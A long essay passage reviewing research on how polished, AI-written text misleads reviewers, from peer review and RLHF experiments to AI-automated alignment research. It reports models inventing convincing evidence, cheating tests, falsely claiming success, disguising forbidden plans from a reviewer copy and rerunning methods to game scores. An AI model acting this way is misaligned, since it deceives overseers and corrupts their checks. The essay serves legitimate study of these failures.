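Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits. AI-written reviews were much harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data. Checking a claim usually requires looking at the data, so this shift could make peer review worse at catching errors. The journal rejected papers with more AI-written reviews about as often as other papers, perhaps because editors ignored those reviews.

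*PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with 11,000 reviews of the same papers by five models. The models' reviews were longer, more positive and more confident, and they often missed specific weaknesses that people had noticed. GPT-5 wrote nearly three times as much as the human reviewers. The researchers gave each model a single prompt, to imitate a lazy reviewer, so a careful reviewer working with a newer model might do much better. Length and confidence are also surface cues, and they could impress the area chair who weighs the reviews.

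In a sample of 18,000 reviews from ICLR 2026, the average score was 4.43 in AI-written reviews and 4.13 in human-written ones. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so the two kinds of review may have covered different papers. ICML's 2026 trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. The two groups' scores for the same 940 papers differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.07.

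That does not rule out AI-written reviews inflating scores, because the ban did not stop people from using AI. Pangram classed 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. If an AI-written review raised a paper's score by 0.3 points, a 13-percentage-point difference in AI use would raise the average by only 0.04, which the trial could easily have missed.

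### Reputation in place of prose

Kusumegi and colleagues expect that if editors and reviewers can no longer judge papers by their prose, they will rely more on an author's pedigree and institution. This would hurt some of the people AI helps most. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had some of the largest gains in output, up to 89% on bioRxiv.

Outside science, evidence suggests that good writing has already lost its value as a signal. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) cites a study of a large freelancing platform where employers stopped paying extra for well-written applications once language models arrived.

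Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how easier writing could lead readers to depend on reputation. Each author has a known chance of being right, and a reader can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. Suppose a reader gains 1 point from using a correct paper, loses 2 from using a wrong one, and gives up 0.2 to check. Readers then ignore authors who are right less than 20% of the time, trust those who are right at least 90% of the time, and check everyone in between. As papers multiply, readers have to spread the same limited attention over more of them, so each check takes more points. When a check takes 0.5 points, readers check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. When it takes two-thirds of a point, they check nobody and trust any author who is right at least 67% of the time.

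In this model, people stop reading unknown authors and stop checking the work of established ones. The process reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking papers proportionally faster than the effort of writing them. However, Kuhle assumes that an author's reliability stays the same. Real authors might become careless once nobody checks them, and their reputations would then be out of date.

There is less direct evidence from peer review. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many authors post a preprint first, so a reviewer can look them up. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ICLR 2026 submissions whose authors had been made public by a preprint with those whose authors had not. Papers from more prestigious institutions received higher ratings in both groups, but the advantage was larger when the names were public. The extra advantage was at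 most 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10 over the whole range of institutions. It was largest for papers near the borderline, where a small difference can decide acceptance.

The effect was statistically significant when Zhao and colleagues averaged the prestige of all the authors' institutions, but not when they used only the first author's. Researchers who post preprints early may also differ from those who don't. Because the data cover a single year, they cannot show whether reputation matters more now than before ChatGPT.

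How journals handle papers that referees have no time to read could also change how much reputation matters. Fourie compares rejecting these papers unread with letting an AI tool screen them. In the example, referees read a quarter of the papers and judge them perfectly, while the tool passes three-quarters of the good papers it screens and a fifth of the bad ones. If 80% of one group's papers are good and 95% of another's, and the journal rejects unread papers, a rejected paper has a 75% chance of being good if it comes from the weaker group and a 93% chance if it comes from the stronger one. With screening, the chances are 47% and 81%, so the author's group matters more to readers judging a rejected paper. If only 10% and 30% of the groups' papers are good, screening narrows the gap from 17 percentage points to 6.

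Conferences are now using authors' track records to limit submissions. ICLR reports that it received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) puts the 2027 number at 60,000, which is not an official count, and shares a claim that it exceeds the total for all earlier years. ICLR's 2027 rules let each author submit at most one paper on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualifying author. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) reports that the preprint server arXiv has also decided to cap how many papers an individual can submit. Both limits reduce the number of papers without anyone having to read them, but ICLR's applies only to teams without an established researcher.

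## Experiments with AI-written answers and training on human approval

Overrating a polished answer from a language model can have wider effects than a reviewer overrating one polished paper, because developers may use the rating to train the model, which then writes more answers of the same kind. Two experiments from 2024 tested whether raters make such mistakes and whether training makes the mistakes worse.

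### Errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously and with uncertainty. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of each answer, and another marked which kinds of error it contained. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

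Crowdworkers underestimated how many answers contained factual errors, especially when the answers were assertive. Their estimate was 5 percentage points below the researchers' for cautious answers, 16 points below for ordinary answers (those written without special instructions), and 22 points below for assertive ones. They also thought cautious answers contained factual errors more often than ordinary ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

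The experiments on confident advice could not show whether an assertive tone hides errors. This experiment comes closer, but its instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, and the people who counted the errors were also testing a hypothesis.

Answers that sounded more assertive also got higher ratings for overall quality (r = 0.68), though the better answers may simply have been more assertive. Factual errors lowered these ratings much less than refusing to answer did. Hosking and colleagues found a hint that training on such ratings makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which its developers had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than Command 52B when raters judged their answers equally good. The two models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would compare the same model before and after this training.

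### The same model before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, made that comparison on two tasks. In the first, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could read the story themselves. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

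For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model on a reward learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on a reward learned from general votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. In all three cases, evaluators approved of more answers after training, but correctness hardly improved.

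| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so evaluators did little better than chance on the reading task even before training, and in one case did worse than chance afterwards. They earned more for correct judgments, and they tried at least as hard with the trained models. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

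Wrong answers won approval in different ways on the two tasks. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently, whereas the untrained model sometimes defended one answer and ended up endorsing the other. The trained model's arguments looked more complete, which is a form of polish. On the programming task, its incorrect code became less readable, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, but better at passing weak tests. One such program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

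### A reward that could not see the story

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup may explain much of this result. They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they reran the training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

The code turned out to cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it classified 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the answer was correct.

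The critics then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but left out part of the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They ran these tests only for the reward based on chatbot votes and did not repeat the evaluation with people. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, since the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions.

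Wen and colleagues answered that the limits were part of the design, because real evaluators often lack full information too. That is a fair defence of the reward model, since a rater with three minutes cannot read a long story either, but a weaker one of hiding most of the story from the model in training, which then had no way to earn approval by being right. The evaluators' mistakes still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to argue well, though not how often ordinary training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

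### Choosing the best of 100 answers

A toy model shows how selection for approval can favour polish, and how much this depends on what the rater can check. Suppose a rater scores each answer by adding its correctness and its polish, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A language model writes 100 answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

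If the score measured correctness alone, the best of the 100 answers would have an average correctness of about 2.5. The sum of correctness and polish has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest sum averages √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Correctness and polish contribute equally to it, which gives

expected correctness = expected polish = 3.55 / 2 ≈ 1.8.

Choosing by score therefore still improves correctness, by about 70% as much as choosing by correctness alone. But correctness and polish each rise by 1.8, so a rater who treats the winner's score as a measure of correctness will think the answer is twice as correct as it is.

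Selection also makes the rater's scores a less reliable guide to correctness, even though the rater's standards stay the same. Across all answers, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.71. If we repeat the contest many times and look only at the winners, it is 0.39. Selection removes the obviously bad answers, and the remaining ones all score highly, some because they are correct and others because they are polished.

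If polish and correctness are instead correlated, with correlation ρ, the winner's expected correctness is 2.51 × √((1 + ρ)/2). If the rater cannot check correctness and scores only polish, the winner's expected correctness is 2.51 × ρ.

| Correlation between polish and correctness | Winner's correctness if the rater scores both | Winner's correctness if the rater scores only polish |
|---|---|---|
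| −0.5 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A rater who can't check anything will pick better-than-average answers if polish tends to accompany correctness, and worse-than-average answers if polish is more common in wrong answers. The reward model that never saw the story belongs in the last column, and giving it the story moved the experiment towards the middle column.

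The 100 answers in this example vary at random, and picking the one that scores highest can mislead people without anyone intending to deceive them. RLHF adjusts the model instead of picking from a list, but it also favours high-scoring answers. It may also weaken the correlation between polish and correctness, if a model learns to make its wrong answers as polished as its right ones.

### Longer explanations

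In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of length by asking 301 participants to estimate the chance that a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. In the main comparison, the model gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words), or only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

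Longer explanations made people more confident in answers, and people were least confident when there was no explanation. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the chance that a participant had more confidence in the correct one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%.

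The models were old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), and newer models may write more useful explanations. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

The wording "I am not sure" also strongly lowered people's confidence, as it should if the model really is unsure. The models' internal probabilities predicted which answers were right much better than people's estimates did. Steyvers and colleagues therefore looked only at answers whose wording happened to match the internal probability, and found that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An honest "I am not sure" could thus be a valid surface cue. Training on approval may discourage it, because the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and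 colleagues rated cautious answers lowest for quality, although about a quarter of those answers were refusals.

### Citations

References look like evidence, and checking them takes time. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had evaluators judge answers from four chatbots in three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant. In one case, a chatbot correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist but then listed changes the charter had made, and no evaluator objected. There were only three evaluators, all members of the research team, so the study is more useful for describing how such mistakes happen than for estimating how common they are.

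*Search Arena* (2025) collected votes from users who compared answers by models that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning a comparison (coefficient of 0.27) as citations that supported the claim next to them (0.29). People who rank models can correct for such preferences statistically, but training a model on the raw votes would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones.

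Researchers seem to be harder to impress with citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between two AI-written answers to scientific questions. An answer with more citations than the other was less likely to be chosen, by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of the difference. One that drew on a wider variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to be chosen, and one with more content that the other lacked was 4.2 points more likely. Length made no significant difference.

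The analysis holds variety constant, so an answer with more citations is often one that cites the same few papers repeatedly. The negative figure therefore does not mean that researchers dislike references. The questions were about science and the researchers could open the sources, so either their expertise or the easier checking could explain why they differed from the users in *Search Arena*. Both studies are correlational, and better answers may differ in ways that neither measured.

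Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs. All four preferred varied citations more strongly (5 to 8 points) than the researchers did, although the models could not open any of the sources. Two of them also strongly preferred longer answers. This matters for training because developers often use models in place of human raters.

### Agreement with the user

Approval can also favour things other than polish. In the most recent of these experiments, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, told two to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave one no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the version without special instructions 60%, and the most agreeable version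 9%.

Two hundred people then discussed policy questions such as the four-day week with one of the versions, and 198 others got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the one without instructions. Its users' final emails were no better or worse.

Training on these ratings would therefore move the model away from its most accurate version. But participants were reacting to a model that disagreed with them more, mostly on matters of opinion. They were not choosing false answers over true ones, because they did not see the questions the researchers used to measure accuracy. More flattery did not raise the ratings either, since the two agreeable versions scored no better than the one without instructions.

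### When evaluators look closely

In the toy model, better checking gives correctness more weight in the score, which suggests that it is the remedy. Experts checked answers successfully in a Polish examination for lawyers who want to join the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public procurement. Candidates have two hours to draft a judgment on a set case and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) submitted judgments written by three language models to the official jury for marking. They also had GPT-4o mark the same texts, giving it the jury's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

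| Author of the judgment | Jury: total | Jury: use of legal provisions (of 30) | Jury: language (of 10) | GPT-4o: total | GPT-4o: use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 0 | 7 | 88 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 7 | 90 | 28 |
| Bielik (a Polish model) | 8 | 0 | 3 | 85 | 28 |

At first the judgments seemed legally valid, even to the jury. On closer reading, the jury found citations of articles that do not exist, the wrong number of judges on the panel and, in GPT-4.1's case, a legal problem that was not in the facts. The jury's first impression is anecdotal, because nobody recorded scores before the close reading. The marks are firmer evidence, though they come from a single case and from models that are now well behind the best. Polish did not persuade experts who knew the law and read carefully. GPT-4o apparently gave correctness very little weight,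 even when it had the right answer.

People without such expertise may gain little from the chance to check. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

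Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote that the only possible conclusion "was that AI was correct".

People who look for errors in an answer and find none can reasonably become more confident in it. Suppose that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that 20 minutes of research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. Someone who finds no error should then be 81% confident. But anyone who does find an error should have no confidence in the answer, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%, whereas in the experiment it rose. Unless participants had trusted GPT-4 too little to begin with, they gave too much weight to finding no error.

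The research helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But participants chose the correct answer only 74% of the time without the list of questions and 73% with it. They would have done as well by accepting everything GPT-4 wrote, which was right 75% of the time. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports similar overconfidence among people who checked claims with the help of AI explanations or retrieved text. Even when they were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

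Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right, and those who did not consult it did best. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can outperform both the person and the model even if the person notices none of the model's errors, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

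GPT-4's list of questions may have failed because it was not very good. Experts who looked at the cases GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The result is evidence against this kind of help from this model. A stronger model or a different method, such as having two models argue opposite sides at length, might do better.

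## Arguments and cases: reviewing AI-written safety research

The Polish jury could check each AI-written judgment against the statute, and any lawyer can confirm that a cited article does not exist. Alignment research often has nothing so definite to check against. Yet a leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe is to have AI agents do more and more of this research as they improve. Bowkis and colleagues, of Britain's AI Security Institute, argue that this could lead people to deploy a dangerous system even if none of the agents tries to deceive anyone.

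### The argument step by step

Under the proposal, each generation of agents works with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next agent is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. A mistake in one assessment can therefore carry over into later ones.

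Direct tests would be too dangerous, so the estimate has to rest on proxies such as honesty tests, and somebody must judge what these imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues compare this with deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Neither task has a formal criterion. People recognise buses reliably, so their ratings can train a model to do the same. But they can be systematically wrong about what an experiment implies, and a model trained on those judgments learns the same mistakes.

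The evidence that experts misjudge such questions is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", and gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They corrected the error because later experiments exposed it. In alignment research, an error could be exposed by the deployment of a misaligned system.

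AI models already oversell their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models are now out of date. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily, and Bowkis and colleagues worry more about the errors that people miss.

### Errors that survive review

Suppose a batch of AI-written papers contains 100 errors. Half are visible, such as faulty code, and reviewers catch 90% of them. The other half are hidden, such as a test that does not measure what the paper claims, and reviewers catch 20% of them. After review, 5 visible errors and 40 hidden ones remain, so the hidden share has risen from 50% to 89%.

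These figures are invented, and the same thing happens when people review human work. Removing 55 errors is an improvement, but a second review by equally skilled people would catch only 12 or 13 of the remaining 45.

Training a model on reviewers' approval adds a further problem. The model can learn to avoid most of the errors reviewers would see, either by fixing them or by replacing them with hidden ones.

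| | Visible / hidden errors in the papers | Errors reviewers catch | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 / 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Model learns to fix visible errors | 5 / 50 | 14.5 | 40.5 |
| Model learns to disguise them | 5 / 95 | 23.5 | 76.5 |

The papers have improved slightly in one case, and in the other 70% more errors get past the reviewers. In both cases reviewers find far fewer errors than before, which makes the papers seem much better.

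In the disputed experiment on reading comprehension, correctness hardly rose when the model saw only a fragment of each story in training, but it rose considerably when a newer model saw the whole story. Whether training for raters' approval improves research or just hides flaws better may therefore depend on whether the model can do the task properly and whether raters can recognise when it has.

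Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why errors may be harder to find in AI-written research than in human research. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Such errors are easy to fix once someone has noticed the pattern. Agents can also produce so many papers that reviewers have less time for each, which is already happening at conferences. Finally, a solution for superhuman systems might depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all, though nobody can yet say how much future research will depend on such arguments.

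### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is right about its own results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave.

For example, suppose that each paper's test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if the agent is safe and 40% of the time if it is scheming. A reviewer initially considers the two equally likely. If the ten tests are independent, ten reassuring results multiply the odds of safety by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, leaving about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

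Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes the tests as often as a safe one. The probability of ten reassuring results is then

if the agent is safe: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

if it is scheming: 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.011.

The chance that the agent is scheming is now about 9%, some ninety times higher. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the theory being wrong, so one good test of the theory would be more useful than a hundred more papers of the same kind, which would hardly lower the risk.

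AI-written papers may share more assumptions with each other than human-written papers do, because copies of one model have the same training. Reviewers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, but they would depend on that agent's judgment.

If reviewers know that AI-written papers contain errors they cannot find, they can also avoid overconfidence by giving each paper less weight. A large number of papers may then change their minds no more than a few good ones would, and much of the research would be wasted. This only works if reviewers know roughly how much to discount each paper, which is hard to learn when nobody tells them which errors they missed.

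### Where polish enters

A test that measures the wrong thing is misleading even in a badly written paper. Polish makes the problem worse only if it discourages reviewers from asking the question that would expose the flaw.

In an invented example, an AI agent reports that a new model is honest. The agent asked the model each of 1,000 questions twice, once neutrally and once with a reason to lie, such as a sales target. It counted the model as honest on a question if the two answers agreed, which happened 990 times. The report presents this in a neat table as a rate of 99%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.2% to 99.5%. But a model that tells the same lie both times also counts as honest. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen, so it doesn't show whether agreement between answers is a good measure of honesty.

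The agent then adds a theorem stating that, with 95% confidence, the two answers would disagree at most 1.7% of the time if the questions people ask in real use come from the same distribution as the test questions. A proof checker could confirm that the proof is valid. But the assumption has little to do with the case people worry about, a model that can recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere. Like the spurious theorems in machine-learning papers, this one makes the report look rigorous without supporting its main claim.

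The report also describes an inconclusive study of the model's internal activity and a test on 40 long programming tasks. The model falsely claimed to have finished 12 of the tasks. The summary presents these mixed results as "three complementary lines of evidence" for honesty, "with limited exceptions on difficult tasks".

| Part of the report | What a reviewer can quickly confirm | What the conclusion also needs |
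|---|---|---|
| Experiment | The code runs, and 990 pairs of answers agree | Agreement between answers shows honesty |
| Theorem | Each step follows from the last | Real use resembles the test |
| Summary | All three studies appear in it | The 12 false claims do not matter much |

A reviewer with two hours could confirm everything in the middle column and approve the report. The problem in the summary is the easiest to catch, since the reviewer only has to compare the summary with the results. To find the flaw in the experiment, the reviewer has to ask how a dishonest model would score, and nothing in the report prompts that question.

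In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon made laypeople see fewer gaps in circular explanations. A theorem in an AI-written safety report might similarly make it harder to notice the gap between a test and real use, though specialists may notice gaps that laypeople miss. Polish can also help specialists, because 12 failures out of 40 are easier to spot in a tidy table than in a page of raw output.

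### Whether research is easier to judge than to produce

Jan Leike is more hopeful about human review. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay about OpenAI's plans, he argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and people can compare phones without being able to build one. If this also holds for alignment research, people can let AI produce most of it and spend their time evaluating it.

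As evidence from science, Leike cites a NeurIPS experiment in which separate committees judged the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and its reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept 77% of the papers.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still have agreed 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The reviews clearly contained some information, but agreement doesn't show that they were accurate. Two committees that both favour polished papers will agree more often for that reason, whether or not the papers are sound.

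Leike's better argument is that human alignment research also depends on people being able to evaluate it. If they could not, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Anyone who expects human researchers to succeed must therefore believe that people can recognise good work. This is a good answer to someone who would reject all AI-written research on principle, but it does not show that people review AI-written research as well as they review each other's.

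Leike also concedes that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate. A malicious system could, for instance, plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. It is also unclear how much easier evaluation is when the evaluator cannot safely run code to see what it does. Leike expects that optimizing too hard for any measure of research quality will eventually produce work that "looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed", though such measures can be useful for a while. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same failure, so they and Leike disagree largely about how soon it will come and whether anyone will notice in time. Leike remained hopeful in a 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable".

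In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people can evaluate work by examining either the output or the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a physics textbook can still ask who wrote it and how. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to get things right, and not just to please a reviewer. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so they need to check its output more thoroughly.

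Some surface cues, such as careful prose, used to be rough evidence of the process behind a piece of work. A language model can write careful prose whether or not it has checked anything, so reviewers need other evidence about how the model works. Carlsmith suggests studying how a system behaves on tasks people can check, and looking at what happens inside it. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the system behaves the same way on tasks they can't check.

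### Benchmarks instead of readers

Researchers can use benchmarks instead of human readers to judge which research succeeds. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project that did this, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten problems, such as deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each method, an agent wrote a short paper, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks.

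The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It combines the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third scores 32%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 55%.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in a goal). For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents never saw. In a test closer to the proposal that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model.

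The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method outperformed the people's ideas on all seven problems for which people proposed any. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest score exaggerates quality, as in the example with 100 answers. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

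Good writing did not raise the agents' benchmark scores, but some agents still tried to mislead their reviewer, another copy of Claude that had to approve the code for each method before training. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In eight of these, the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern", one wrote. None of the eight reached the top three for its problem. In most of the other 31, the agent ran the same method again, hoping to get a better score by chance, and one of these reruns did reach the top three.

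Somebody still had to choose the benchmarks and decide what they show about a model in real use, which is one of the hard-to-supervise judgments in the original argument. Chen and colleagues accept this and limit their claims to problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade free-form answers, so the style of those answers could still affect the score.

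The paper's own summary sounds slightly firmer than its details. According to the PDF's abstract, the methods work "while preserving general capability" (the web version has "largely preserving"). According to an appendix, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so each method passed the check. But if the methods had no effect on this ability and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results share the same 200 prompts, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. The appendix notes that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline, which someone who read only the abstract would miss.

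### A conclusion accepted and its support faulted

Without a benchmark, reviewers have to weigh the argument itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

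Three researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

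Readers would have learned very little if METR had said only whether the risk was low. They also need to know why, because limited capabilities are reassuring only until a more capable model arrives, and the same methods might then fail to detect the danger.

The report also shows how correlated evidence can arise in practice. Anthropic bases its claim about undetected misalignment partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both kinds of evidence are weaker.

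The review shows that experts can judge a conclusion separately from the support for it, but not how polish affected them, because they read only one version of the report. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The report is also not a clear case of AI-written research, although it includes Claude's assessment of the report's argument.

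The evidence was still hard to judge when METR had more access. METR saw extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, outside readers have to rely partly on METR's reputation, which is an authority cue.

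### Measured and inferred links

The case for worrying about polished safety research is a chain, and the evidence for its links varies.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Researchers must judge powerful systems through proxies | Reasoning from the danger of direct tests |
| Experts misjudge what proxies show | Historical cases, but no measured error rate for alignment research |
| Training on approval can raise approval without correctness | Measured on reading and programming tasks, though critics dispute the reading setup |
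| Reviewers miss more errors in AI-written safety research than in human work | Inferred |
| Shared assumptions make assessments overconfident | Follows from probability, but the size of the effect in real assessments is unknown |
| Polish makes safety reviewers miss more errors | Inferred from experiments with other readers and texts |

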